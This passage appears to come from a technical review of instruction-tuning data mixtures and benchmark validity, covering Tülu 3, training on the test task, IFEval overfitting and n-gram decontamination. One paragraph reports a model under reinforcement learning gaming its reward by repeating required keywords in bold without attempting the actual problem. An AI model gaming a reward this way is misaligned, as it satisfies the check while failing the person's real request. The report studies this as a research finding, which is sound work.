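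The same list weakens a result from the Flan Collection experiments. When Longpre and colleagues left out the chain-of-thought datasets, the average score on five chain-of-thought tests fell sharply. Two of the five, GSM8K and StrategyQA, are on the list, and a third, CommonsenseQA, is the source of the questions in another dataset on it. Much of that fall may therefore have happened because the model no longer trained on the tested tasks. This explanation does not apply to the much larger fall on BBH, because BBH was not in the training data.

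Some improvement on GSM8K seems possible without its training set. Training on ShareGPT raised the score from 14.5 to 27.0, though it wasn't built to teach maths. Chatbots tend to answer maths questions step by step, so training on their conversations exposes a model to many worked solutions. Some users may also have pasted in problems from GSM8K itself.

The gain also depended on letting the model write out its reasoning. The human mixture raised the 65-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score from 50 to 60 when the model wrote out its steps, but lowered the score from 14.0 to 8.5 when the model had to answer immediately.

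### BBH improved only for immediate answers

BBH is the better guide to reasoning on held-out tasks. The human mixture barely changed the BBH score when models wrote out their reasoning, moving it from 39.3 to 39.6, but it helped at every model size Wang and colleagues tried when the prompts asked for the answer alone.

| Model size | Answer alone, before | After | Written-out reasoning, before | After |
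|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B | 37.1 | 43.9 | 39.3 | 39.6 |
| 30B | 41.4 | 46.8 | 49.5 | 50.6 |
| 65B | 46.2 | 53.1 | 58.1 | 54.8 |

This is the reverse of the GSM8K result. A plausible explanation is that, on each benchmark, the model improved when it answered in the format that the training data used for similar questions. The mixture's grade-school maths problems came with worked solutions. Most of its other reasoning questions came from FLAN V2, whose responses average only 31 tokens, so they trained the model to answer immediately.

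In an extreme case, training on Super-NaturalInstructions raised the 7-billion-parameter model's BBH score from 32.2 to 37.4 when the prompt asked for the answer alone, but cut it from 33.0 to 3.3 with written-out reasoning. The model could still solve questions when answering directly, so the damage must lie mostly in how it wrote out its reasoning and final answer. At 13 billion parameters both scores collapsed, so this dataset's unusual format can harm direct answers too.

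At 65 billion parameters, tuning on any of the datasets lowered the score with written-out reasoning, by 3.3 points for the human mixture, 3.7 for the larger mixture and 2.3 for ShareGPT alone. The larger mixture raised the same score in smaller models, by 5.5 points at 7 billion parameters, 4.0 at 13 billion and 2.4 at 30 billion. Wang and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning does not strengthen abilities that are already strong in the base model, and can make the model forget some of them.

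More varied reasoning data helps on held-out tasks, though by much less than 24 points. Kim and colleagues gave OpenAI's Codex model 1.84 million examples from 1,060 Flan Collection tasks, along with the correct answers, and had it write reasoning steps to explain each answer. They then trained Flan-T5, the version of T5 tuned on the Flan Collection, on these explanations. When tested with written-out reasoning, its BBH score rose from 34.1 to 38.4 at 3 billion parameters and from 38.6 to 42.2 at 11 billion.

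Extra training time does not explain this gain. A plain 3-billion-parameter T5 trained only on the new data also beat Flan-T5, scoring 38.0 with about an eighth as many examples. But part of the gain may again come from the form of the answer. Flan-T5 often wrote no reasoning even when prompted to, and Kim and colleagues had to force every model to produce at least eight tokens before answering.

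### Task collections diluted the chat data

The 13-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 58.1% on AlpacaEval when trained on Open Assistant alone, but 35.0% when trained on the human mixture, which included all of the Open Assistant records. The short answers in the task collections seem to have made the model less likely to write long, conversational ones.

The task collections had a stronger effect than their share of the text would suggest. Open Assistant supplied only 14% of the records but roughly half of the response text, going by the average lengths that Wang and colleagues report. This may be because each response has one opening and one end marker, however long it is, so the task collections supplied four fifths of the examples of how to begin an answer and when to stop.

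Model size did not make up for the loss. The 65-billion-parameter model trained on the human mixture won 43.4% of its comparisons, while a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Open Assistant alone won 51.4%. The larger model scored higher on MMLU, at 60.4 against 33.0.

These win rates reflect length as much as quality. Across the 13-billion-parameter models, the win rate had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of different tokens in a response, which therefore accounts for about 92% of the variation in win rates (0.96 squared). Wang and colleagues doubt that GPT-4 judges responses only by their token counts, given how well it does on other tasks, but they warn that its preferences can hide differences in the models' abilities.

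Human ratings support the warning. Eighteen researchers and students judged responses to 332 requests, marking a response as acceptable if it answered the request without significant errors or repetition. They found the responses of the 65-billion-parameter model trained on the human mixture acceptable more often than those of the 7-billion-parameter Tülu model, even though the smaller model scored higher on AlpacaEval. So part of the drop from 58.1 to 35.0 probably reflects shorter responses rather than worse ones, though the experiment does not show how much.

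The human mixture also produced less safe models than Open Assistant alone, and length does not obviously explain this loss. Wang and colleagues prompted the models to produce hateful text about various groups. The 13-billion-parameter base model did so 83% of the time, compared with 5% after training on Open Assistant and 77% after training on the human mixture. At 7 billion parameters, the rates after training were much closer, at 39% and 52% respectively, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the result is a reason to test for safety after mixing datasets, even when one of them was safe by itself.

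### Does tuning teach ability or only style?

The Tülu experiment appeared during a debate about what instruction tuning can achieve. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues argued in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) that models trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models learn to copy their style but not their content. The same month, Chunting Zhou and colleagues made the broader claim in *LIMA* that a model gets almost all its knowledge and ability from pre-training, and that a small set of good examples is enough to teach it how to respond.

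Wang and colleagues agreed that no open dataset brought a model close to the best proprietary ones. But they replied that the results differed too much between datasets for imitation to teach only style. ShareGPT nearly doubled the GSM8K score, and a set of GPT-4 responses to the Alpaca requests raised HumanEval from 28.6 to 36.6. If copying a teacher taught only style, the choice of data should matter little on tests like these, which have a single right answer. Wang and colleagues concluded that imitation can bring large improvements if the data covers a wide enough range of skills.

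The reply shows that tuning changes more than tone, but a higher score does not always mean a new ability. Tuning on Super-NaturalInstructions lowered BBH scores by almost 30 points, even though the model had not forgotten how to solve the questions. A gain could likewise come from getting the model to use what it had already learned.

Another of their comparisons suggests that this happens a lot. They trained four base models of about 7 billion parameters each on the same larger mixture.

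| Base model | Pre-training tokens | GSM8K after tuning | BBH after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 180 billion | 13.5 | 27.9 |
| Pythia | 300 billion | 16.0 | 29.2 |
| LLaMA | 1 trillion | 25.0 | 38.5 |
| LLaMA-2 | 2 trillion | 37.0 | 44.2 |

LLaMA and LLaMA-2 scored 10 and 12 on GSM8K before tuning, and 25 and 37 after the same tuning. LLaMA-2's longer pre-training had evidently given it an advantage that barely affected its score until it was tuned. Changing the base model also changed BBH scores by up to 16 points, far more than either mixture did at any size.

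*The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) reports that Llama-2 models tuned on FLAN scored higher on tasks resembling their training data than on other tasks. The two sets of tasks may differ in difficulty, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Tuning adds more than "style", because writing out a correct solution to a maths problem takes more than the right tone. But the evidence from 2023 is closer to the sceptics' position than to the idea that instruction data builds general reasoning. The large gains came on tasks or forms of answer that were in the tuning data, and their size depended heavily on pre-training.

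### What a later mixture contains

By 2024, human-written instructions and task collections had become a minor part of instruction-tuning mixtures. AI models wrote most of the responses in the mixture for Tülu 3 (Lambert et al.).

| Purpose | Share of prompts | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 35.6% | Problems that GPT-4o wrote to suit short character descriptions; two public maths datasets |
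| Programming | 15.1% | A public dataset of coding problems; Python problems written to suit characters |
| General chat | 12.4% | WildChat, with small amounts of No Robots and Open Assistant |
| Safety | 11.8% | Harmful requests, and harmless ones that look harmful |
| Knowledge and reading | 11.2% | FLAN V2, with some scientific texts and tables |
| Other languages | 10.6% | Aya, a multilingual instruction dataset |
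| Precise instructions | 3.2% | Requests with constraints of the types that IFEval tests |

Lambert and colleagues arrived at these shares by trial and error. They first built a separate mixture for each skill, ignoring all other benchmarks, to see roughly how high each score could go. They then combined these mixtures, looked for skills that lagged, and added or removed datasets. They replaced ShareGPT with WildChat because ShareGPT's users had never agreed to let anyone train on their conversations.

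The new mixture was much better than its predecessor. The table compares it with the Tülu 2 mixture on 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base models.

| Mixture | MMLU | BBH | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 | 61.8 | 57.1 | 60.4 | 42.3 |
| Tülu 3 | 62.1 | 67.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 |

The MMLU score, which mostly reflects knowledge, hardly changed, but the BBH score rose by 11 points, more than either mixture had raised it in 2023. A mixture can evidently raise held-out reasoning scores substantially, which counts against the strongest version of the claim that tuning teaches only style.

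### Removing one part of the mixture at a time

To find out what each part contributed, Lambert and colleagues retrained the 8-billion-parameter model with one part missing. In the table, "character-based data" covers all the maths problems, programming problems and precise instructions that GPT-4o wrote to suit character descriptions. The AlpacaEval scores come from a newer version of the benchmark that corrects for response length.

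| Removed | Average of 12 benchmarks | GSM8K | MATH | BBH | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.1 | 76.2 | 31.5 | 67.9 | 72.8 | 12.4 | 93.1 |
| Maths data | 58.2 | 64.1 | 23.5 | 68.9 | 70.6 | 12.0 | 93.5 |
| WildChat | 58.9 | 75.8 | 31.8 | 65.6 | 70.1 | 7.5 | 95.2 |
| Character-based data | 58.6 | 76.8 | 30.1 | 68.3 | 53.6 | 13.5 | 93.9 |
| Safety data | 58.0 | 76.9 | 32.6 | 68.3 | 71.0 | 12.4 | 74.7 |

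Chance could account for some of these differences. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so Lambert and colleagues repeated the full run with different random seeds to measure their effect. Five runs of the 8-billion-parameter model had average scores between 59.8 and 60.1. Every removal lowered the average by at least 1.2 points, four times that range, so each part contributed something. The 70-billion-parameter model varied more. Its three runs had average scores between 70.0 and 72.6, a range wide enough to hide all the effects on the average in the table if they were the same size in the larger model.

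The score on a single benchmark also varies more than an average over twelve. The five averages have a standard deviation of about 0.13 points. If the variation is about equal on each benchmark and independent between them, the standard deviation on one benchmark should be $\sqrt{12} \approx 3.5$ times as large, or about 0.45 points, and that of the difference between two runs about 0.6. This estimate is rough, because small benchmarks like HumanEval are noisier than large ones, but it suggests treating differences of a point or less as chance.

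By that standard, each specialised part mainly improved the skill it targeted. Without the maths data, the GSM8K score fell by 12 points and the MATH score by 8. The safety score fell by 18 without the safety data, and the IFEval score fell by 19 without the character-based data. The IFEval drop is unsurprising, because part of the character-based data trains the model on the kinds of constraint that IFEval tests.

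Lambert and colleagues write that the character-based data also helped on GSM8K, but their table shows that the score rose slightly when they removed it. The mixture had nearly 50,000 character-based problems at grade-school level, though the model may already have learned the same thing from the other maths datasets.

The maths data did not measurably improve reasoning outside maths. The BBH score was one point higher without it, even though removing it cut the mixture by more than a third. Lambert and colleagues found that average performance kept improving as they added data, so the smaller mixture should, if anything, have scored lower.

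WildChat had the broadest effect. Removing it lowered scores on 10 of the 12 benchmarks, including by 2.3 points on BBH and 2.7 on IFEval. It makes up under 11% of the prompts and was not designed to teach reasoning, yet removing it lowered the BBH score, while removing three times as much maths data did not. The variety of real users' requests may be what helped. WildChat's responses come from GPT-4, so the test does not show that human-written responses would have the same effect.

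None of these removals accounts for more than a fraction of the 11-point gain on BBH over Tülu 2. Some of the gain may come from data that the tests did not remove, such as the programming problems. Removal tests also miss contributions that two datasets share. If maths and programming data both teach a model to work through a problem in steps, removing one has little effect because the other is still there. Removing the maths data did not lower the BBH score, so this mixture did not need it for BBH, but it might still help in a mixture without other worked solutions.

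### Choosing individual records

All these experiments add or remove whole datasets, but Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) selected individual records in *Fixing It in Post*. They combined the Tülu 3 mixture with SmolTalk, a mixture of about a million records that Hugging Face made for small chat models. About 95% of Tülu 3's records are single exchanges, while 70% of SmolTalk's are longer conversations. SmolTalk also has much more editing, creative writing and advice.

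Djuhera and colleagues first compared the two mixtures using the same base models and training settings. They then had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct label every record with its task type, the clarity of the request and the quality of the response.

In a trial on a tenth of the data, Llama-3.1-8B scored lower on IFEval and HumanEval after training on only the best records, about 80,000 of them, than after training on a sample of about 100,000 Tülu 3 records. Filtering for quality had also changed the mix of tasks. Requests for information, for example, made up 25% of Tülu 3 and 20% of SmolTalk but only 12% of the selection.

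Djuhera and colleagues therefore added about 3,000 slightly weaker records from task types that the filter had thinned out. They report that this raised Llama's HumanEval score by 2.5 points and its GSM8K score by 2.8. But the HumanEval gain is only 4 problems out of 164, and both gains are small enough to be chance. The IFEval score, which they had particularly hoped to improve, fell by half a point on Llama and rose by 3.3 points on the smaller SmolLM2.

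They applied the same recipe to the full datasets to make TuluTalk, which has 808,000 records. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training data | Average of 14 benchmarks | IFEval | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.7 | 12.5 | 50.6 | 65.0 | 46.5 |
| Tülu 3 | 50.3 | 74.1 | 74.4 | 62.9 | 39.1 |
| SmolTalk | 51.4 | 74.5 | 74.8 | 62.9 | 45.5 |
| TuluTalk | 51.6 | 74.8 | 74.8 | 63.9 | 43.5 |

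TuluTalk's 0.2-point lead over SmolTalk would mean little by itself, but TuluTalk also had the highest average on four other base models, by 0.2 to 0.5 points. If the three mixtures were equally good, one of them would come first on all five models by luck only about once in 81 tries. So the advantage is probably real, though very small. It may also be partly specific to these benchmarks, since Djuhera and colleagues adjusted their recipe after seeing their scores on them. More usefully, TuluTalk matched the larger mixtures with 14% fewer records than Tülu 3 and 23% fewer than SmolTalk.

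Most of the improvement can come from training on far fewer records. When Djuhera and colleagues trained Llama on a random tenth of the Tülu 3 mixture, its average rose to 48.1, with about three quarters of the gain from the full mixture. The proportion was the same for SmolTalk. This fits the view that much of tuning consists of showing a model how to use what it already knows, which takes relatively few examples.

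IFEval rose from 12.5 to about 75, by far the largest change in the table. A base model can fail this test even if it is able to write three paragraphs. GSM8K rose by 24 points. MMLU fell slightly with every mixture. BBH also fell with every mixture, by as much as 7 points with Tülu 3.

The fall on BBH that Djuhera and colleagues found may differ from the 67.9 that Lambert and colleagues report for the same mixture and base model because the two groups ran the benchmark differently. Lambert and colleagues let the model write out its reasoning, while Djuhera and colleagues used a public leaderboard's version, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options. In 2023, training on a mixture full of short answers improved BBH scores when models answered immediately, but not when they wrote out their reasoning. The model trained on Tülu 3, which is full of worked solutions,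 did badly when it had to answer immediately.

The pattern does not hold for SmolLM2, which has only 1.7 billion parameters. All the mixtures raised the same BBH score on that model. Still, anyone who tested Llama in only one of these two ways would reach the wrong conclusion about how the Tülu 3 data affected its reasoning.

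## Can scores rise because training was aimed at the test, with no leaked questions?

Scores can rise without leaked questions because they depend partly on how familiar the model is with the test's question type and answer format, as the two BBH results for the Tülu 3 mixture suggest. Developers can build that familiarity without using any test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. They found that it could explain nearly all of the lead that newer base models had over older ones on MMLU and GSM8K at equal amounts of pre-training.

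Training aimed at a test sometimes also improves the underlying skill. In Tülu 3, the maths data helped as much on an unfamiliar maths benchmark as on the targeted one, but the data aimed at IFEval helped only on IFEval.

### How task data enters training

Some developers add task data on purpose. The developers of Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP Neo put instruction data into pre-training, and those of StableLM 2 rewrote part of their pre-training text to look more like question answering. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 added task data indirectly, by testing candidate pre-training mixtures on benchmarks and using the results to choose among them. This favours text that resembles the benchmarks, even if nobody deliberately looked for it.

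Olmo 3 combines both routes. Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models on different blends of text, measured how well each predicted the correct answers to benchmark questions, and calculated which blend should do best. They saved most task data for a later phase, partly because its strong effect on test results would have obscured the effects of other sources. That later phase used 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the total, and combined task data with high-quality general text. The phase raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average on three maths benchmarks from 23.5 to 59.8.

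### Giving every model the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They divided the models at November 2023, because technical reports began to mention these practices at about that time. Newer models often have more pre-training, so they estimated the lead at equal computation by fitting

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

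Here $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is the computation used in pre-training, $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Models do no better than guessing until $\log C$ reaches $c_e$, after which accuracy rises with slope $\alpha$. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' average lead. The lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

Their remedy is to give every model the same amount of extra training on the test task before comparing scores. For MMLU, they fine-tuned all 56 models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 maths problems from two public collections. The newer models' lead fell to 0.5 points on each benchmark, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Older models improved greatly, some from the level of guessing, while newer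 models gained little, as one would expect if the newer models had already been trained on the task.

They then tested the remedy on a difference whose cause they knew. Using only older models, they fine-tuned a copy of each larger one on the task data and compared the copies with the originals. Then they gave both groups the full preparation.

| Lead, in points | MMLU, before | MMLU, after | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after |
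|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones | 7.3 | 0.5 | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Fine-tuned copies over originals | 8.6 | 0.6 | 22.3 | 0.6 |

The fine-tuned copies had roughly the same advantage as the real newer models, and the remedy removed that advantage. The main findings also held for another 36 instruction-tuned and chat models.

Giving every model the same fine-tuning before the test also changes comparisons between model families. On unadjusted scores, Qwen 1.5 looked better than Llama 2, and every Pythia model scored at chance. After the fine-tuning, all three families improved with computation at almost the same rate, and none was clearly superior. A model can therefore score at chance because it hasn't been trained to take that kind of test. On MMLU, older models needed about $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations of pre-training to do better than guessing, roughly the amount used for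 the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, the threshold fell to about $6 \times 10^{20}$, roughly the amount used for the 410-million-parameter Pythia.

### Familiar format or leaked answers?

The newer models might instead have led on MMLU because test questions had leaked into their pre-training data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this by changing the question format. MMLU questions normally come with four options, and the model picks one. In a "cloze" evaluation, the model never sees the options. The researchers compute how probable each answer is as a continuation of the question and count the most probable one as the model's choice. A model that had memorised the answers should do well in both formats, whereas practice with multiple choice should help only when the options are listed.

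ARC (school science questions) and HellaSwag (sentence completion) normally use cloze evaluation. The table shows the gap in points between newer and older models.

| Benchmark | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, after the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

Listing the answer options created a gap between newer and older models where there had been almost none. On MMLU, switching to cloze evaluation, which doesn't list the options, cut the gap to 0.8 points. So the newer models were mostly better at multiple choice and did not necessarily know more.

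The evidence against leaks is less direct for GSM8K, where the model has to work out a number and no equivalent test exists. If the newer models had memorised many test answers, they should have kept some of their lead after the older models were trained on other problems, but they kept almost none. This result is an average, so individual models could still have been contaminated.

### Preparation or distortion?

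Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard training on the test task as cheating. They compare it to athletes training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is more than two kilometres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage there, but the organisers let everyone train that way, and athletes came to see it as a good way to prepare for any race.

The comparison suits maths problems better than multiple choice. Someone who wants help with arithmetic benefits from a model trained on arithmetic, but few people need a model to choose between four options. Even when the training is useful, raw scores can mislead someone choosing a base model. Developers usually adapt a base model before releasing a product, and the fine-tuning in this experiment took very little computation compared with pre-training. Anyone who picked Qwen 1.5 over Llama 2 for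 its raw scores would have chosen an advantage they could have added themselves with little computation. As with training on GSM8K's own training set, the score is legitimate but weak evidence of general ability.

The remedy cannot show how the newer models got their lead. The result would look the same if they had become better at maths by training on better general text, as long as 600,000 practice problems were enough for the older models to catch up. There can also be progress when the lead is zero, because the comparison holds training computation constant. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters took about as much computation to train as Llama 2 with 70 billion and performed about as well, but it is much cheaper to run.

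The remedy also requires suitable task data and the ability to fine-tune every model, which rules out many commercial ones. It does not show whether the practice taught something useful beyond the test. Checking that requires a control benchmark, a second test of the same ability that training did not target.

### Training for IFEval's 25 constraints

Instruction-following is a good test case because IFEval measures it with a short, public list of constraints. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) reports that the benchmark has 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint, such as a word limit or a required keyword.

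Lambert and colleagues built training data for Tülu 3 from the same list. They wrote one or two example instructions for each of the 25 types, 33 in all. They then used GPT-4o to generate 29,980 new instructions and their responses from these examples, and added them to the character-based data.

The control benchmark IFEval-OOD ("out of distribution") was written to test whether the model had learned to follow constraints in general. It has 52 new types of constraint, such as putting an emoji at the end of every sentence or starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. The control for maths was DeepMind Mathematics, which has 56 categories of problem.

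| Removed from the Tülu 3 mixture | IFEval | IFEval-OOD | MATH | DeepMind Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.8 | 17.6 | 31.5 | 32.3 |
| Character-based data | 53.6 | 18.0 | 30.1 | 31.8 |
| Maths data | 70.6 | 18.3 | 23.5 | 23.3 |

The maths data added 8 points on MATH and 9 on the control benchmark. The character-based data added 19 points on IFEval but none on the new constraints. The model seems to have learned IFEval's 25 constraints rather than how to follow constraints in general.

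The IFEval-OOD score rose to 23.9 after preference tuning, so the benchmark can show gains from training even though its new constraints are much harder. That increase may reflect some real transfer, although the preference data also included requests with IFEval's types of constraint.

In an early experiment for Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues got a broader benefit from the same kind of data. They added instructions with constraints, again written to suit characters, to a mix of 100,000 reasoning examples. IFEval rose from 35.7 to 70.4, MMLU from 52.4 to 64.1, and AlpacaEval from 19.0 to 34.2. Adding ordinary chat data instead raised IFEval to 48.8 and MMLU to 58.3, so more than a third of the IFEval gain may have come from practice at answering requests of any kind, which the reasoning mix lacked. Their table does not include results on unfamiliar constraints.

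Lambert and colleagues also conclude that models in general overfit to IFEval, meaning that they fit its particular constraints better than the general skill of following instructions. Their evidence is that every model they tested scored far lower on IFEval-OOD. That gap alone is weak evidence, since harder constraints would lower the score of even a model that had never trained for IFEval. The order of the models is stronger evidence, because the final 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 scored 1.8 points above Llama 3.1 Instruct on IFEval but 1.8 points below it on IFEval-OOD.

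### Old and new constraints side by side

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, developed this idea into a public benchmark, IFBench. It has 300 prompts and 58 types of constraint that are not in IFEval, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. The requests come from previously unreleased WildChat conversations, and people checked that each constraint was compatible with its request.

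Ettinger and colleagues ran both benchmarks on a range of models.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.4 | 31.3 |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B Think | 85.5 | 55.1 |
| OLMo 2 32B Instruct | 85.8 | 36.4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 86.5 | 37.3 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 89.0 | 47.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 93.8 | 68.1 |

The top four models score within about a point of each other on IFEval but are 24 points apart on IFBench. If IFBench were just a harder version of the same test, models with nearly equal IFEval scores should also score close together on IFBench. A score of 85 on IFEval is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will follow a constraint it has not practised.

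Training can improve performance on new constraints if it covers enough variety. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 types of constraint for training, none of which appear in IFBench, and added them to IFEval's 25. They then trained the preference-tuned Tülu 3 model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each constraint it met. Its score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench.

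Several choices made the training carry over better:

- Increasing the number and variety of training constraints helped on IFBench. How many of IFEval's own constraints were among them mattered much less.
- Putting up to five or six constraints in one training prompt helped, even though IFBench prompts have at most two.
- Varying the numbers in a constraint helped on IFEval. A model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20. Training on a range wider than the test's worked at least as well as training on the test's own range.

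With the same training prompts, reinforcement learning beat DPO by 10 points on the familiar constraints in IFEval (89.7 to 79.7), but by only 1.3 points on the unfamiliar ones in IFBench.

The gain on IFBench is limited evidence of general skill. Pyatkin and colleagues designed the training constraints to cover abilities that models lacked, including counting, copying and formatting, and IFBench has categories for all three. In OPT-IML's terms, IFBench is therefore only partially held out, because its new constraints test types of skill that the training covered.

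The scoring also does not depend on whether the response answers the request. In one training prompt, the model had to work out how far a flower shop should cut its prices and include several unrelated keywords. It wrote the keywords in bold over and over and did not attempt the problem. The model's AlpacaEval score fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

When Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward for answer quality, AlpacaEval recovered to 31.6, but IFBench dropped from 44.6 to 30. Much of the original IFBench gain may therefore have come from prioritising the constraint over the request. However, they stopped this run after 1,100 steps, compared with about 2,000 for their typical run, so shorter training may explain part of the drop.

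The experiment also resembles the remedy for training on the test task, because Pyatkin and colleagues gave the same training to three instruction-tuned models, from the Tülu 3, Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2 families. The models' IFBench scores ranged from 16.7 to 31.3 before this training and from 44.6 to 45.9 after it. Most of the difference on IFBench disappeared once the models had equal preparation, as it did on MMLU and GSM8K. The IFEval scores did not converge in the same way, and OLMo 2 remained about 15 points behind the other two.

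This matters for Olmo 3's high scores because Pyatkin and several of the same colleagues worked on the model. About 30,000 of the reinforcement-learning prompts for Olmo 3 Think come from their training set for constraints. Extending reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps raised the model's IFBench score from 47.6 to 68.1, while its AlpacaEval score fell from 74.2 to 69.1. The model probably did become better at following unfamiliar constraints, since the 58 in IFBench were not in the training set. But its 31-point lead over Qwen 3 32B is not a fair measure of general ability unless Qwen had similar training.

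Newer benchmarks test a wider range of constraints. *LIFT* (2026) adds constraints on what a response must contain and constraints that apply to only part of it, whereas those in IFBench apply to the whole response. Like IFBench, it comes with a training set. Developers can use this set to improve instruction-following, but LIFT is then no longer a clean control for models trained on it.

### Choosing on one set of benchmarks and testing on another

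Developers can also fit a model to a benchmark by using its scores to make decisions. Suppose a team compares twenty equally good mixtures on a benchmark where chance moves the score by a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the highest of the twenty scores will be about 1.9 points too high. That advantage disappears on a benchmark that wasn't used to choose the mixture.

Lambert and colleagues guarded against this by dividing their benchmarks into a development suite, which they used throughout the project, and an unseen suite.

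| Skill | Development | Unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU, PopQA, TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro, GPQA |
| Reasoning | BBH, DROP | AGIEval English |
| Maths | MATH, GSM8K | DeepMind Mathematics |
| Programming | HumanEval, HumanEval+ | BigCodeBench |
| Instruction-following | IFEval, AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval-OOD, HREF |
| Safety | Six safety tests | None |

The developers did not look at scores on the unseen suite while building the models, so that they could later measure how far their choices of data, algorithms and settings had fitted the development benchmarks. They also designed the unseen suite's prompts separately, to be closer to how people normally ask questions. A lower score on the unseen suite can therefore reflect an unfamiliar format as well as overfitting.

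Lambert and colleagues' choices improved average scores on unseen benchmarks as well as development ones. They compared one benchmark of each kind for every skill except safety. Between instruction tuning and the final 8-billion-parameter model, the development average rose from 64.9 to 68.8 and the unseen average from 29.9 to 32.4. At 70 billion parameters, the unseen average rose by 3.4 points, slightly more than the development average.

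The maths results were less consistent. The later stages raised the smaller model's MATH score by 12 points but its DeepMind Mathematics score by only 3. Lambert and colleagues attribute this mainly to formatting. MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language for formulas, and the model had learned to use LaTeX everywhere. On DeepMind Mathematics, this interfered with both the model's reasoning and the program that extracted its answers.

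The instruction-tuning mixture also held up on average, but not every part of it did.

| Removed | Loss on development average | Loss on unseen average |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Safety data | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Character-based data | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| Maths data | 1.9 | 2.5 |

On the development benchmarks, the character-based data looked like the most valuable part of the mixture, but IFEval alone accounts for 3.8 points of its 4.3-point benefit. On the unseen benchmarks, its benefit is small enough to be due to chance. The benefits of WildChat and the maths data were nearly as large on the unseen benchmarks or larger, so ranking the three by development scores alone would have put them in the wrong order.

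Tülu 3's standing against other models also changed between the development and unseen benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter version beat Llama 3.1 Instruct on the development average, 65.1 to 62.9, but lost on the unseen average, 34.2 to 36.4. The 70-billion-parameter version led by 2.1 points on the development average and trailed by 4.1 on the unseen one. Safety tests, which have no unseen counterpart, explain only part of the reversal, because Tülu 3 still leads by more than a point on the development average at both sizes when they are excluded. Overfitting to the development suite is a plausible cause, but Lambert and colleagues point out that Llama's developers may have used some of the "unseen" benchmarks themselves.

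Ettinger and colleagues similarly separated development benchmarks from held-out ones for the Olmo 3 base models. They held out MMLU-Pro, DeepMind Mathematics, BBH and the programming benchmark LBPP, and did not run them before release. The 32-billion-parameter base model scored 61.9 on the development maths benchmarks, almost the same as Llama 3.1 70B's 62.0, but only 29.6 on DeepMind Mathematics, against Llama's 40.3. In programming, it led Llama on the development benchmarks and also on LBPP, where it scored 21.8 against Llama's 11.8.

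Ettinger and colleagues describe a single evaluation suite for the instruction-tuned and reasoning models, with no unseen part, and they used it to choose learning rates and checkpoints. The suite contains IFBench, as well as GPQA and AGIEval, which were unseen for Tülu 3, and BBH, which the team had held out for the base models.

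## How is overlap between training data and test questions found and removed?

Developers usually look for overlap by searching the training data for runs of words that also occur in a test question. This takes little compute and finds copies and light edits, but it can miss a short question if two words have been changed. Comparing texts by meaning can also find paraphrases, though it takes more compute and produces more doubtful matches. Readers therefore need the details of the search to judge a claim that a dataset has been "decontaminated".

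### Shared runs of words or characters

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. For example, "how many are left" contains two 3-grams, "how many are" and "many are left". In 2020, OpenAI searched GPT-3's training data for 13-grams that also appeared in test questions, and some developers still use that length. *MiST* (2026), a report on training models for cybersecurity, describes a strict version. The software converts all text to lower case and removes punctuation, so that differences in capitalisation or punctuation cannot hide a match. It then collects every 13-gram in the test questions and reference answers, and flags any training record that contains at least one of them.

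For GPT-4, OpenAI searched for runs of 50 characters, or roughly nine English words. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, use runs of the same length. They start one at each word of a test question and calculate

$$\eta = \frac{\text{number of runs that occur in the corpus}}{\text{number of runs in the question}}$$

They call a question clean if $\eta$ is below 20%, dirty if it is at least 80%, and suspicious in between. The runs can come from different documents, so a question could in principle count as dirty even if its parts never appear together.

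### The rule in Tülu 3

Lambert and colleagues used shorter runs but required more of the question to match. Their rule has three steps:

1. A token in a test question matches a training prompt if it lies in an 8-gram that the two share.
2. The question overlaps with the prompt if more than 50% of its tokens match that one prompt.
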